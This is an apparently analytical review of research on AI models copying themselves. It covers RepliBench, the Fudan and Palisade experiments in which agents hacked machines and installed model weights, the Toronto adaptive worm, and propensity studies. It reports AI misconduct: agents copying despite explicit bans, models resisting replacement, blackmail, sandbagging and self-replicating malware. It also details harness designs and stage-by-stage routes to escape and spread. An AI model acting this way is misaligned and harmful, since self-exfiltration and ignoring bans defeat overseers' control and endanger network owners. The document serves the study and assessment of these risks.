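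The RepliBench testers also saw models notice that the environment was simulated and refuse to go on, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or stop early despite instructions. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, would be more worrying. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. This is reassuring about crude sandbagging, but the monitor could have missed a model that left its reasons out of the transcript.

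A failed test is stronger evidence that an agent lacks a skill when agents with the skill rarely fail. Suppose an agent with the skill would still fail one test in five. An agent without it is then at most five times as likely to fail. That is decent evidence for most purposes, but weak support for deploying a model if a mistake could not be undone. Better elicitation is the obvious way to strengthen it.

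A pass can also mislead, because any automatically scored test is vulnerable to an agent that gets the score without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which are separate from RepliBench.

### Why two studies point in opposite directions

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies related to loss of control. Two of them, RepliBench and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, were about replication. The second, from Fudan University in China, reported that models had copied themselves. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

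The reviewers gave both studies the same marks, "reasonable" on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. But they concluded that RepliBench made autonomous replication "weakly implausible" and that the Fudan study made it "weakly plausible". Under their rules, that combination gets an overall rating of "speculative". The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so "speculative" here means that two moderately good studies disagree, not that replication is unlikely.

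The reviewers attribute the disagreement to a difference in breadth and depth. RepliBench covered many separate skills, including raising money and passing identity checks, and models fell short on some of them. The Fudan researchers tested fewer skills in a more integrated scenario, and their models succeeded. Both results can be true of the same model, which might be able to copy itself on a machine it is given but unable to obtain one. Much of the conflict comes from having to count each study as evidence either for or against the ability to replicate. Neither label fits RepliBench well, because it found that models succeeded on most task families but failed on a few important ones.

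The coverage marks for both studies were close. The reviewers' scoring guide lists, as an example of *insufficient* coverage, a test of autonomous replication through isolated subtasks with no end-to-end integration. That description fits RepliBench, and one of the three raters marked its coverage insufficient, but the other two outvoted that rater. The raters split the same way on the Fudan study's coverage. If both votes had gone the other way, each study would have counted as speculative by itself. The overall rating would have been the same, but because the evidence was poor rather than conflicting.

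The review was already dated when it appeared. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not score AISI's trends report or the Palisade experiments. Those later results weaken the evidence against replication, but they don't show an agent that keeps replicating without help while it acquires resources and avoids detection, which the reviewers also found missing from both earlier studies. The reviewers suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. If so, the evidence could remain weak even after a model had acquired such an ability.

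## Experiments in which models copied themselves end to end

The Fudan University study that Uuk and colleagues compared with RepliBench came out in March 2025 and was the second from its group. The first, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), came out three months earlier. It tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with roughly 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). The researchers gave each model a harness with a command line, told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, and provided no further help. In ten trials each, Llama made a working copy five times and Qwen nine times.

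Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Five successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. But even the low end is well above zero, and the leading companies were then reporting that their own, stronger models could not copy themselves.

A copy counted as a success only if it had the same functions as the original, kept running and did not depend on the original. Two programs therefore had to be running at the end, one serving the model and one connecting it to its tools. This requirement was stricter than the one in ARC's 2023 tests, where GPT-J stood in for the agent's own model, because a full copy can make further copies. When the researchers told the agents to pass the replication instruction on to their copies, both models succeeded at least once.

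None of the agents refused the task, but some failed in basic ways. In three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate. For example, it overlooked that a copy needs a running model, or it started a dummy program in the model's place. In another failed trial, an agent ended the attempt by shutting down the server running its own model, because it suspected a conflict between two programs.

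The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 agents, each built on a different model. Eleven of them succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best agents, built on Mistral Large and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each succeeded in 70% of trials. An agent built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

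Requiring only one success in ten trials is a generous standard, much like RepliBench's pass@10. But an agent that rarely succeeds could fail all ten, so some of the other 21 may also have been capable of replication.

Success also rose with general ability. Agents' success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with their models' average scores on LiveBench, a public test of general skills, and no model averaging below about 39 copied itself. This fits the ARC team's 2023 observation that GPT-4 improved at replication tasks without anyone training it for them.

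### How much the Fudan results prove

One objection is that copying files to a place the agent can already reach is a modest feat. The group's 2025 definition specifies a target device that the agent "has access to". The researchers gave the agent a passkey that it could present to get a new virtual machine on the same physical server, and its project folder already contained scripts for starting the model. The researchers left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it, but this is ordinary work for a system administrator.

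Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, makes much the same criticism of earlier replication studies in *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He accepts that they tested replication and were useful tests of administrative skill, but he wanted to know whether a model could get into a computer it was not supposed to use and then carry out all the other steps there.

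The objection is right about the difficulty of the task, but the results still have some value. OpenAI had reported a score of zero for GPT-4o on its replication tasks in the same year that a weaker open model succeeded nine times out of ten in Shanghai. The Fudan group attributes the difference to the companies failing to get the best performance out of their models, but the Fudan task may also have been easier. The companies had not published enough about their harnesses for anyone to tell how much each explanation contributes. In either case, a zero on one laboratory's version of the task was poor evidence that models could not replicate.

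### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported on the harder case. Each run of their main experiment used two simulated machines. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application that the researchers built with a single weakness. The agent knew which machine to attack but had to find the weakness. It then had to take control of the machine, install a full model there and get the copy to answer requests.

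| Agent's model | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
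| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 |

Excluding refusals is reasonable for a measure of ability, but it assumes that the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the others. The choice matters most for GPT-5.4, whose rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. In a real outbreak, though, a copy that refused to continue would make no further copies.

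Refusals are unreliable, however. The largest Qwen model refused in none of its 114 runs against one target but in 327 of 421 runs against two others. The researchers attributed the high rate to one target's name appearing in the prompt.

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, not their own weights. Air and colleagues use these results to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up, which is fair.

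Air and colleagues also say that the small Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, but the two were tested under different conditions. GPT-5.4 had to move and start the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, while the small model only had to move itself. GPT-5.4 also did the whole job in one session, whereas the researchers had the Qwen agents hand the copying to a fresh second agent so that the first would not run out of context. With so few runs, either model's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%.

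Even so, the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, in nine months, is far too large to be luck.

### Where the runs failed

The researchers recorded how far each run got. For Qwen3.5-122B, 47 runs began without a refusal.

| Stage | Runs that passed it | Share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 45 of 47 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 of 45 | 76% |
| Logged in | 31 of 34 | 91% |
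| Gained full control | 30 of 31 | 97% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Found the model files | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Copied the weights | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Started the model | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Copy answered requests | 9 of 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Each share counts only the runs that passed the previous stage, so this calculation doesn't have to assume that failures are independent, as a similar one for RepliBench's separate tasks would. The intermediate numbers cancel, leaving 9 out of 47.

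The agent gained control of the target in 64% of runs, but only 30% of those produced a working copy. Half of the agents that had full control never started the second agent. If all of them had, and the later stages had succeeded at the same rate, the overall rate would have been 38%. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran in a different harness, got past the same point in 27 of 28 runs. It lost most of its runs when looking for login details and when starting the model.

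Some of the larger model's trouble may therefore have come from the software around it. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to agents running out of context or file transfers timing out. They did not tune the harness for any particular Qwen model or train any model for the task, so the 19% may well be an underestimate of what a determined person could achieve with the same weights.

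The 30% is also lower than the 70% that a smaller and older Qwen achieved at Fudan, where the agent did not have to break in. The newer model is presumably no worse at copying files, but it had more data to move and an extra handoff, and it lacked Fudan's neatly arranged folder. Success rates from different replication experiments can't be read as a trend unless the set-up stays the same.

Within the Palisade study it did stay the same across the three Opus releases, and the stage counts show what improved.

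| Stage | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained full control | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Copied the weights | 8 of 35 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Started the model | 4 of 8 | 26 of 32 | 34 of 35 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 of 4 | 6 of 26 | 29 of 34 |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so later Opus models could not improve on that step. Opus 4.5 was much better at moving the weights but usually failed at the last step, getting the installed model to respond. Opus 4.6 usually succeeded at that step too. The gap between breaking in and getting a model running was even wider for GPT-5, which took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never got a model started.

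According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers say the jump closely follows advances in autonomous hacking and coding. For Opus, the stage counts support only the claim about coding. All three releases could break into this target, so it was too easy to show whether their hacking had improved. The 81% is mainly evidence that Opus 4.6 can install a large model on an unfamiliar machine, and is weak evidence of how often it would break into a defended one.

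The small open-weight models did have room to improve at breaking in. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control in 36% of its runs, while its successor with the same number of parameters, Qwen3.6-35B, did so in 81%.

### Copies that make copies

A copy that answers requests may still be unable to make further copies. To test this with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers saved the machine as the agent had left it after a successful run, then used it to launch an attack on a new target. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% for the third (6 of 94), again with refusals excluded.

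The falling rates come from the copying stages, where the later agents did worse, perhaps because they were working on machines that another agent had set up. They gained control of their targets more often than the first agent had, in 94% and 96% of runs. The copies themselves are unlikely to have deteriorated, since a weights file copies exactly.

If an agent had only one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about one time in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), which is why the four-machine run mattered. For that run, the researchers used Qwen3.6-27B and did not use the saved machines. Each machine had a different weakness. They started the agent once, in Canada, and it spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step.

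One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate in the main experiment, three steps in a row would succeed about one time in 27.

In a test, one failed attempt ends the chain, but outside the laboratory the agent could try another machine. A population of agents grows as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. An agent with a 6% success rate could therefore spread if it had enough time and targets, but one with an 81% success rate would die out if its copies were removed quickly enough.

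### The figure of 13,000 replicas

Palisade also published a simulator that projects how quickly copies could multiply. It uses the success rates and replication times from the experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that in one simulated scenario, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. The researchers describe this result as an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

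Doubling gives a figure of the same order. At about 50 minutes a step, twelve hours allow 14 doublings, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. But doubling assumes that every attempt succeeds. At an 81% success rate, each round multiplies the number of agents by 1.81 instead of 2, and 14 rounds give only about 4,000. Reaching 13,000 in twelve hours at that rate takes 16 rounds of 45 minutes each, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a replication. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but whether the estimate is realistic depends on its assumptions.

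Assuming unlimited targets means assuming that an agent never has to look for one. If finding a suitable machine took as long as taking it over, only half as many rounds would fit into the twelve hours, and the total would fall from 13,000 to its square root, about 114.

The projection of 13,000 agents also assumes that every machine is as weak as the ones in the test. If only one in ten were, and an attempt took just as long on the others, growth would fall from 81% a round to about 8%, and there would be three or four agents after twelve hours. Agents that gave up quickly on difficult machines would spread faster, but the total would still be far below 13,000. If only 1,000 weak machines were within reach, growth would stop at 1,000 agents before the twelve hours were up.

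The figure of 13,000 copies also assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, but the copies that Opus made in the experiment were Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time. If the original agent kept succeeding 81% of the time and its copies 19%, sixteen rounds would produce about 65 copies. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to copy its own weights, which it could not access.

In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ladish calls the search for targets a somewhat difficult problem but not necessarily a very difficult one, and he does not think it would hold agents back for long. There are billions of computers, and by his account millions of suitable graphics processors among them. He may be right, but his team did not test this. The calculations above suggest that the time and failures in the search would matter far more than whether an agent takes 45 minutes or 50 to replicate.

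### Soft targets and noisy transfers

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who compared the Palisade agents to ordinary malware, accepts that this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. In remarks reported by Futurism, however, he describes the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases" and expects that the results would look much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

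Air and colleagues concede most of this. They note that their targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Each application also stored the login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps. They reply that AI hacking is advancing anyway, and that their new contribution is what comes after the break-in.

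That is a good defence of the study, since the earlier agents failed at installing and running the model. But it also means the study gives much better evidence about copying than about hacking, and the chance of an outbreak depends on both.

O'Reilly's other objection is that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be so conspicuous that somebody would almost certainly notice before the spread got out of control. Air and colleagues agree that replication produces visible signs, including large transfers and unusual activity on the graphics processors, but reply that such signs are routine wherever people run AI models.

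Both seem to be right, but about different networks. A transfer of that size would stand out in an ordinary office, but an office has few machines that could run the copy. Most machines that could are in places where people move model files every day. The destination might still stand out there, since an administrator who sees a model leaving for another organisation's server has a reason to ask why. The objection also weakens as models get smaller, because copying them takes smaller transfers.

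Palisade's strongest reply is that a replication takes under an hour, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, a figure that Air and colleagues draw from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because many intruders try to avoid notice, and O'Reilly argues that an agent copying itself could not. If its transfers did reveal it, companies might detect it within hours, although even a few hours would allow several more rounds of copying.

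The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* see the study more as an indication of where AI-powered hacking tools are heading than as a case of rogue AI. The experiment's design supports that reading, because in every run a person had told the agent to break in and copy itself.

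## Evidence on whether models try to copy themselves

The Fudan and Palisade agents were following instructions, so the only evidence of propensity from those runs was how often a model refused. If models copy themselves only when instructed, the danger is misuse, and replication tests only their ability. Replication also tests their alignment if they start copying themselves without being asked.

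Studies of whether models try to copy themselves differ mainly in how strongly the set-up pushes them to do it. Researchers can order a model to copy itself, tell it to survive, give it a goal that others obstruct, or give it ordinary work. An attempt is stronger evidence that the model is inclined to copy itself when the push is weaker.

### Why staying in operation helps with most goals

The main theoretical reason to expect models to try to copy themselves is instrumental convergence, which gives an agent a reason to keep running even if it does not value its own existence. If someone stops the agent, a copy can continue its work. Copies can also share the work, so copying may be useful even to an agent that faces no threat.

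Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a 30% chance if someone stops it, and it expects a 20% chance of being stopped. A copy that was sure to survive would raise its overall chance of success by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 12 percentage points. But if a successor would take over when the agent is stopped, with an 88% chance of achieving the goal, the copy would add only 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.88), or 0.4 points, and even a slight reluctance to break rules would outweigh that.

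So the argument applies only if the agent cares about a result that would come after someone might stop it, expects that nobody else will achieve that result, and gives little weight to people's objections. Many of the jobs people give agents take only minutes, and a well-aligned agent would treat permission as part of the job. The argument is a reason to expect more pressure towards copying as tasks get longer, but we can't tell from it whether current models act on that pressure.

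### Agents told to keep a service running

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. The team, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ran each agent as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. In one setting, an automated process kept removing instances of the service. The agent's instructions, which did not mention copying, made continuous availability its "primary mission" and told it to take "appropriate measures" if instances disappeared.

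Eighteen of the 21 models made a copy in at least one of their ten trials. Eleven made more copies than the task needed in this setting, which appears to be what the abstract describes as a tendency towards uncontrolled replication in over 50% of agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies, 90 in ten trials.

These results are weak evidence that models want to survive, because the task was to survive. The researchers counted it as complete only if the agent set up a new, separate group of instances, so the "escape" they measured was a requirement for success. The experiment also involved no self-exfiltration. The copies stayed on the owner's cluster, and for closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o, each copy consisted of the agent's software and settings, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

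*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the February 2026 report from the same laboratory, presents the same experiment with an identical table of results, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. It covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 for other risks, but its replication table includes no models from after May 2025. The report concludes that survival threats "fundamentally alter model behavior".

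The study's other setting provides a check on that conclusion. Agents there had to keep response times down as requests increased, and nothing threatened the service. The comparison below averages the rates that Zhang and colleagues give for each model.

| Share of trials | Rising workload | Instances removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy, all 21 models | 75% | 62% |
| More copies than needed, all 21 models | 34% | 32% |
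| More copies than needed, 15 open-weight models | 41% | 19% |
| More copies than needed, 6 closed models | 17% | 63% |

Across all the models, copying did not increase under the threat, but the closed models made excess copies much more often. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from making them in none of its ten trials to making them in nine. The closed models may have pursued the mission more effectively than the open-weight models, and their copies were also quicker to start because no weights had to be moved. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threat.

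Many of the excess copies seem to have come from confusion. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement service, then checked the original, saw that it was still shrinking and set up another. Qwen3-8B enlarged a service that was not its own, which would not have helped it survive. Under the rising workload, both Qwen3 models made excess copies less often when they reasoned first, but the difference was only two trials in ten for each model and could be due to chance. In one of the runs with reasoning, the agent checked whether its new copies had started before adding more.

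An agent that copies itself out of confusion can still do damage. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies on a user's cluster without limit. Their concern is reasonable for small teams that let an agent manage their machines directly, but tighter permissions would address much of it.

### Adding a ban and then a threat

A variation on the workload task, run with four models, is a better test of the survival motive. The researchers first forbade the agent to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Then they kept the ban and added a warning that they would shut the agent down and replace it with another if it failed.

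| Trials with at least one copy, out of ten | Standard task | With ban | With ban and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the change in o4-mini as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. But with the threat, the behavior appeared in only one more trial out of forty, a difference well within chance. The o4-mini agents made ten copies in total with the threat and two without it, though the ten came from only three trials. The wording of the threat also weakened the test, because an agent that cares only about its work has much less reason to keep itself running if another agent will take over.

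More worryingly, some models kept copying themselves despite the ban. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every trial, and Qwen3-32B in nine out of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying completely, but their table shows that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. An agent that does something forbidden to finish a job has an alignment problem, whether or not it cares about survival.

The set-up partly excuses the agent. The instructions required it to restore the service but forbade the obvious way to do it. The agent could reply only with a command or a declaration that it had finished, so it could not ask a person which instruction took priority. It might have raised the conflict if it had been able to.

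### Agents whose goals conflict with other people's plans

Earlier experiments put the model's goal in conflict with what people planned to do with the model. In 2024, Apollo Research tested models that had reason to believe they would be replaced. That year, Greenblatt and others reported that Claude 3 Opus had tried to take its own weights under special training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts staged scenarios from 2025 in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown.

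When AISI introduced RepliBench, it described a growing body of evidence that leading models may try to deceive people or evade human control "under the right conditions". Researchers who build scenarios to test for such behaviour look for conditions that produce it. When they succeed, they show that a model can choose the behaviour, but the rate they observe does not estimate how often the model would choose it in normal use. Lynch and colleagues describe four new failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. These are serious, but none is an attempt to replicate.

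Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a much less dramatic conflict, in a scenario based on something the researchers had seen in real use. They told three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

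All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents locked one another out of accounts, stopped one another's programs and deployed what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Anthropic does not mention any instruction to copy anything or any threat of shutdown. It does not say how often agents deployed self-copying code, or report that any agent copied its weights or started another instance of itself.

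The study is therefore evidence about how agents protect their work, and only indirectly about whether they would protect themselves. It supports one step of the instrumental argument, because the agents used self-copying code to advance an ordinary task when nobody had suggested it. An agent willing to make its code persist for the sake of a task might also make itself persist if it could.

How these conflicts ended varied widely by model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict was never resolved, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents arranged a performance contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up the goals their users had assigned rather than defend them at any cost.

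But some Mythos agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the others, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In this case the agents could undo what they had done. If an agent had released copies of itself before the truce, it might not have been able to recall them afterward.

### Agents given ordinary work

In December 2025, AISI reported that it did not yet have evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. This is only limited reassurance, because agents in RepliBench are told what to do and so have little opportunity to start replicating on their own.

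Zhang and colleagues' workload task is closer to ordinary work, and 18 of the 21 models made copies in it without being explicitly told to. Three instances were enough to restore the service, and the Claude models made exactly two extra copies in every trial, as an administrator would have wanted. Copying without an instruction is therefore a sign of misalignment only when the agent goes beyond what the people in charge have authorised, or would authorise if asked.

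Developers' assessments of newer models are less specific. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on "self-initiated risky behavior" but is less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. That category of behavior is broad, so the improvement doesn't show how often the model attempts self-exfiltration.

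OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is justified, because Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

### A means to a task or a response to cues

One interpretation of these experiments is that a model tries to survive because survival helps it finish the task. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yufei He and others in support. That work suggests that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, may develop intermediate goals such as self-replication while pursuing another goal.

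The other reading is that a model responds to cues. In the human writing it learned from, people and fictional machines usually resist when threatened, so a scenario about imminent shutdown encourages the same response. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study of models that protect one another. In it, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models train on human data and that humans are "protective by default". Axios suggests that apparent loyalty may be a statistical imitation of human behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute prefers to say that models are "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better.

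An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by varying whether the instructions mention shutdown and whether a copy would help with the task. In every version, the agent would be able to work out that someone was going to stop it.

| | A copy would help finish the task | A successor will finish it just as well |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions threaten shutdown | Copying fits both readings | Copying suggests a response to cues |
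| Agent learns of the shutdown only from routine records | Copying suggests a means to the task | Copying fits neither reading |

The most useful observation would be a model that copies itself when this helps the task, with or without the threatening language, and stops when a capable successor is available, which would be strong evidence for the instrumental reading. A model that copied itself whenever the instructions mentioned termination, even when the copy served no purpose, would support the other reading. Copying in the bottom right cell would be the most disturbing result, because it would suggest that the model valued survival for its own sake.

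No existing experiment covers the whole table. The removal of instances in the Shanghai study belongs in the top left cell, where we would expect copying on either reading. Anthropic's programming conflict is closer to the bottom left, because the agents made their code persist without any mention of shutdown. This slightly favours the instrumental reading, although the agents were preserving their work rather than themselves.

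A model that copies itself only in response to cues can still be harmful. Companies do retire models, and an agent with access to internal messages may come across a discussion of its own replacement. If such a message prompts it to copy its weights, the copies will run just as well whether it was reasoning towards a goal or imitating a story. The cause matters more for prevention, because removing dramatic language from an agent's surroundings might stop a model that follows cues, but not one that has worked out that copying is useful.

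### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI saw this in a few of the transcripts it searched for deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The test would underestimate the model's propensity to replicate if it behaved well because it suspected someone was checking. The test would overestimate that propensity if the model guessed the purpose of an obviously artificial scenario and acted out the story it thought was expected.

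Small samples also make it hard to rule out replication attempts. If a model makes no attempt in ten trials, its true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers need even more trials if the model holds back when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would attempt to replicate in 1% of the situations it took to be real, but never when it recognised a test, and that it recognised nine tests out of ten. The observed rate would fall to 0.1%, and testers would need about 3,000 trials, instead of about 300, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

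Researchers can look for a model's motives in its internal activity as well as in its output. AISI tested this approach on deliberate underperformance, using probes (classifiers that look for signs of it inside the model). The probes worked well on small models, but both the probes and the monitors that read the model's output were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. These methods might eventually show why a model copied itself, but they are not yet reliable enough to do so for the most capable agents.

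Even an accurate average rate of replication attempts could mislead, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. Similarly, a model could behave well in almost every situation but have one rare situation in which most of its running instances would try to copy themselves at once.

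## Small models spreading across cheap devices

O'Reilly objected, according to Futurism, that huge file transfers would give a replicating agent away. This objection and the objection that suitable hardware is scarce both assume that each copy needs its own large model. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested replicators that avoid this need, either by sharing a model between machines or by using a smaller one.

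### A worm that shares processors

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a preprint released in June 2026, describes a worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built around a model that fits on a single graphics processor. The team was led from the University of Toronto.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. The Toronto worm's agent examines each machine, plans an attack and changes the plan if the attack fails, so a patch blocks only one of its possible attacks.

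The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs the model there. On other machines it installs only the agent software, which sends prompts to an infected machine that has the model. The worm can therefore occupy a cheap internet-connected device that could never run the model, without sending the weights to it. A copy on such a device is less independent than a Palisade replica, because it can't plan if it loses contact with every machine that has the model.

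Models of this size usually do badly at long attacks. They lose track of what they have found, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models lacked information more than judgement, so they built a harness to supply it. The harness divides the attack into eight phases and checks that the agent has finished each one before it starts the next. It also records the agent's findings and gives the model only the facts and guidance relevant to its current step. The researchers did not train the models further, so the results support the earlier worry that a poor harness can make a capable model look incapable.

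The test network had 33 virtual machines standing in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The researchers cut it off from the internet and enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not interfere. In each of 15 runs, they launched one agent and left it alone for seven days.

| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
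| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines with a copy of the worm | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (7 at most) |

The preprint reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, not by the 33 machines.

The Toronto worm left copies on almost 90% of the machines it fully controlled. In the Palisade experiments, the largest Qwen model produced a working copy in only 30% of the runs in which it gained control. The two rates measure different tasks, because the Toronto harness was built for spreading and its copies on machines without a suitable processor didn't need model weights.

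The agent also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. An old model can therefore exploit new flaws as long as it can look them up. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself.

The 62% comes from a test network in which every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, so the figure is not an estimate for a real company. The worm also started with access to processors outside the network, which stood in for machines it had already compromised. The experiment shows how an outbreak might continue, but not how a worm would get its first processor.

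### Why many weak copies can outlast their failures

Guan and colleagues found that any single agent's attacks were fragile, but the worm made up for this by running many copies. As with RepliBench's repeated attempts, a low success rate matters less when there are many tries. If each attempt on a difficult machine has a 5% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts will succeed. The copies shared login details and reserved targets so that no two worked on the same machine.

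Having many copies also makes a worm harder to remove. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 copies, they have only a 12% chance of finding them all (0.9²⁰), and any copy they miss can reinfect the cleaned machines.

Both calculations assume that the copies fail independently, but the copies all use the same model and harness, so a defence that stops one may stop the rest. Disabling every machine with the model would also leave the remaining copies with nothing to direct them, so Guan and colleagues go too far when they claim that the worm would keep running after the loss of any subset of infected machines. Where processors that can run the model are rare, a large outbreak may depend on a handful of machines.

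### One model on fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's experiments on replication without data-centre hardware. One tested whether cheap devices could together run a fairly capable model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and used them jointly to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters.

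A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that each box held two layers. To produce each token, a piece of text averaging slightly less than a word, the calculation has to pass through all 15 boxes in turn.

Splitting the model solves the memory problem, but it makes the system slow and easy to interrupt. If each box is available 95% of the time and no spare holds the same layers, all 15 will be available together only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The boxes in the test shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would be slower because they would have to pass each result over the internet.

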